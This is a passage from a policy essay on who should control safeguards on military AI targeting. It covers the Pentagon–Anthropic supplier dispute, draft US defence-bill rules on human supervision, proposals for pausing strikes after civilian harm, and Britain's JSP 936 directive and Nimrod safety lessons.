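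Letting companies set the safeguards also raises a question of legitimacy, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary under oath, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. A company can't see most of the intelligence behind an attack. If five suppliers each set their own rules, an officer might get five different answers about one lawful target, and soldiers could die while someone worked out which model would help.

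This is a strong case against letting a supplier intervene during an operation, but a much weaker one against terms the supplier states in advance, because the Pentagon can read them and buy something else. Anthropic also said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in Claude. The appeals court answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

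The court is right about the risk, but the Pentagon could deal with it without removing the supplier. If it ran the model on its own computers, tested each new version before installing it and kept the old one ready, a supplier couldn't switch anything off in the middle of a battle. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for removing the supplier entirely rather than examining every use of Claude, which would have been slow and expensive.

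Anthropic argues that the supplier knows how its model fails. If the company learns that Claude invents coordinates when two documents disagree, it would be reckless to say nothing, and it may be the only one able to fix the fault. The fix might make Claude return no target in such cases. Under a broad reading of the majority's definition, that change could count as denying a function, whatever the supplier's reason for it. The department could avoid the problem by approving the fix, but a nervous supplier might not offer it.

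Suppliers can't be relied on to keep safeguards in place over the long term, though, because they compete for contracts. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon in the same week that Anthropic refused. If one company keeps a restriction and its rival drops it, the restriction may only change whose model is used. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking a designation, which gives that company a reason to give in sooner.

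| Who controls the safeguard | What they know best | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How the model fails | The company changes its terms, or the customer changes supplier |
| Armed force | The target and how urgent it is | A commander bypasses it, or the secretary rewrites the policy |
| Legislature | What the public has agreed to accept | A later law removes it, or nobody enforces it |

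Suppliers, officers and the law are each suited to a different part of keeping safeguards in place. Suppliers could have a duty to report faults and a guarantee that the government won't punish them for reporting. Officers would run the check, because only they can judge a particular target in time. The law would forbid officers to switch off the check unless a named person recorded the reason.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 targets on the first day of attacks on Iran had carried warnings about old data. Commanders could still have struck them, but someone would have had to sign for each one. Many officers would find that harder than dismissing 200 warnings on a screen. The signatures would also give investigators a record of who knew about the warnings.

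### Proposals for binding rules

The US Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 comes closest to this division of labour. Liang describes a framework that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, give supervisors adequate monitoring data, and include fail-safes that allow manual control. It would prohibit the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, so its sponsors don't see safeguards as a way to stop these weapons.

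The draft's weaknesses include keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and setting no acceptable error rate. Manual control is also of limited use if an enemy has jammed the link. The draft's main advantage over Directive 3000.09 is that a defense secretary couldn't waive it by memo.

The rules had bipartisan support in committee. They largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its own text. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military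 Use of AI*, urged Congress to include strong limits in the final bill.

The House's version was less specific, so the outcome depended on negotiations between the chambers. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the test office's deputy directors, regional test hubs and an alternative testing route for some programmes. These could strengthen testing or only speed it up, depending on how the Pentagon applies them. The Senate committee's framework will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass a version that includes it and the president signs that version.

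Congress could go further and require a pause in a weapon's use after grave civilian harm. The Senate committee's incident repository would record the harm but wouldn't prevent further strikes. Armed forces already accept such pauses when their own people die. After an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight American airmen, the US military grounded the whole fleet for about three months. It did this before finishing its investigation because other Ospreys might have had the same fault.

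The same reasoning applies to targeting. If one outdated entry led to the strike on a school, other entries in the database were probably outdated too. But at the average rate of the Iran war's first 38 days, pausing all strikes for 72 hours would postpone about 1,000, some of which might protect soldiers or cities from missiles. Commanders would therefore be strongly tempted to deny that the harm had occurred.

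A narrower pause would cover only attacks that could go wrong for the same suspected reason. After Minab, Central Command could have suspended strikes on buildings in towns when it had no recent picture of the building, and continued striking missile launchers in open country. Planners could have lifted the pause for each target as a new picture arrived. This might have delayed strikes on a small part of the target list by a few days.

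The trigger for a pause would be hard to design. If only the military's own findings counted, commanders could avoid a pause by investigating slowly. The military might also miss civilian deaths, as the coalition in Iraq did for most of the strikes that killed civilians. If any report counted, an enemy could force a pause by inventing one. A workable rule might let an official outside the chain of command order a short pause on credible evidence, such as verified video of the site. The official could be wrong, but a mistaken three-day pause covering a limited class of buildings would usually do much less harm than a second strike on a school.

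Such a rule seems unlikely to be adopted. It would take an operational decision away from commanders during a war, and the government objected when a supplier seemed able to do that. The objection is weaker against Congress, which has authority to make rules for the armed forces, but a president could still veto the bill or argue that it interferes with command.

### How Britain does it

Britain has put more of its safeguards into general rules for military AI. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, but JSP 936 covers AI across defence, including software that only advises people. A British equivalent of Maven would therefore fall under JSP 936 even if it controlled no weapons.

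JSP 936 requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams have to assess risks throughout a system's life, and the most serious cases go to senior officials or ministers. The directive distinguishes what people "must" do from what they "should" do. Since 2022, British policy has required people to have "context-appropriate" involvement in identifying, selecting and attacking targets. That phrase is about as vague as the American "appropriate levels".

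JSP 936 is also department policy, not law, so a future defence secretary could relax it, much as an American secretary could rewrite Directive 3000.09. There appears to be no public British survey like GAO's showing how many responsible officers have enough staff, or whether any has stopped a project.

British experience with aircraft shows why that information matters. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after air-to-air refuelling and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The ministry had paid for a safety case for the aircraft, and officials had accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved treated the work as a formality because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe.

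The government responded by creating a military aviation regulator separate from the people who operate the aircraft. The regulator later became part of the Defence Safety Authority, which can order an unsafe activity to stop. A separate regulator protects people better than another document would, because it doesn't lose a mission when it grounds an aircraft. But the authority deals mainly with accidents, and a deliberate strike on a wrongly identified building would probably be a matter for commanders. Britain could give the authority, or a similar body, the power to inspect targeting software and suspend a faulty version.

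Britain may soon need safeguards that hold under the pressure of war. Its 2025 defence review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons, and the government promised more than £1 billion for it. As in the United States, one of the main aims is to strike faster.
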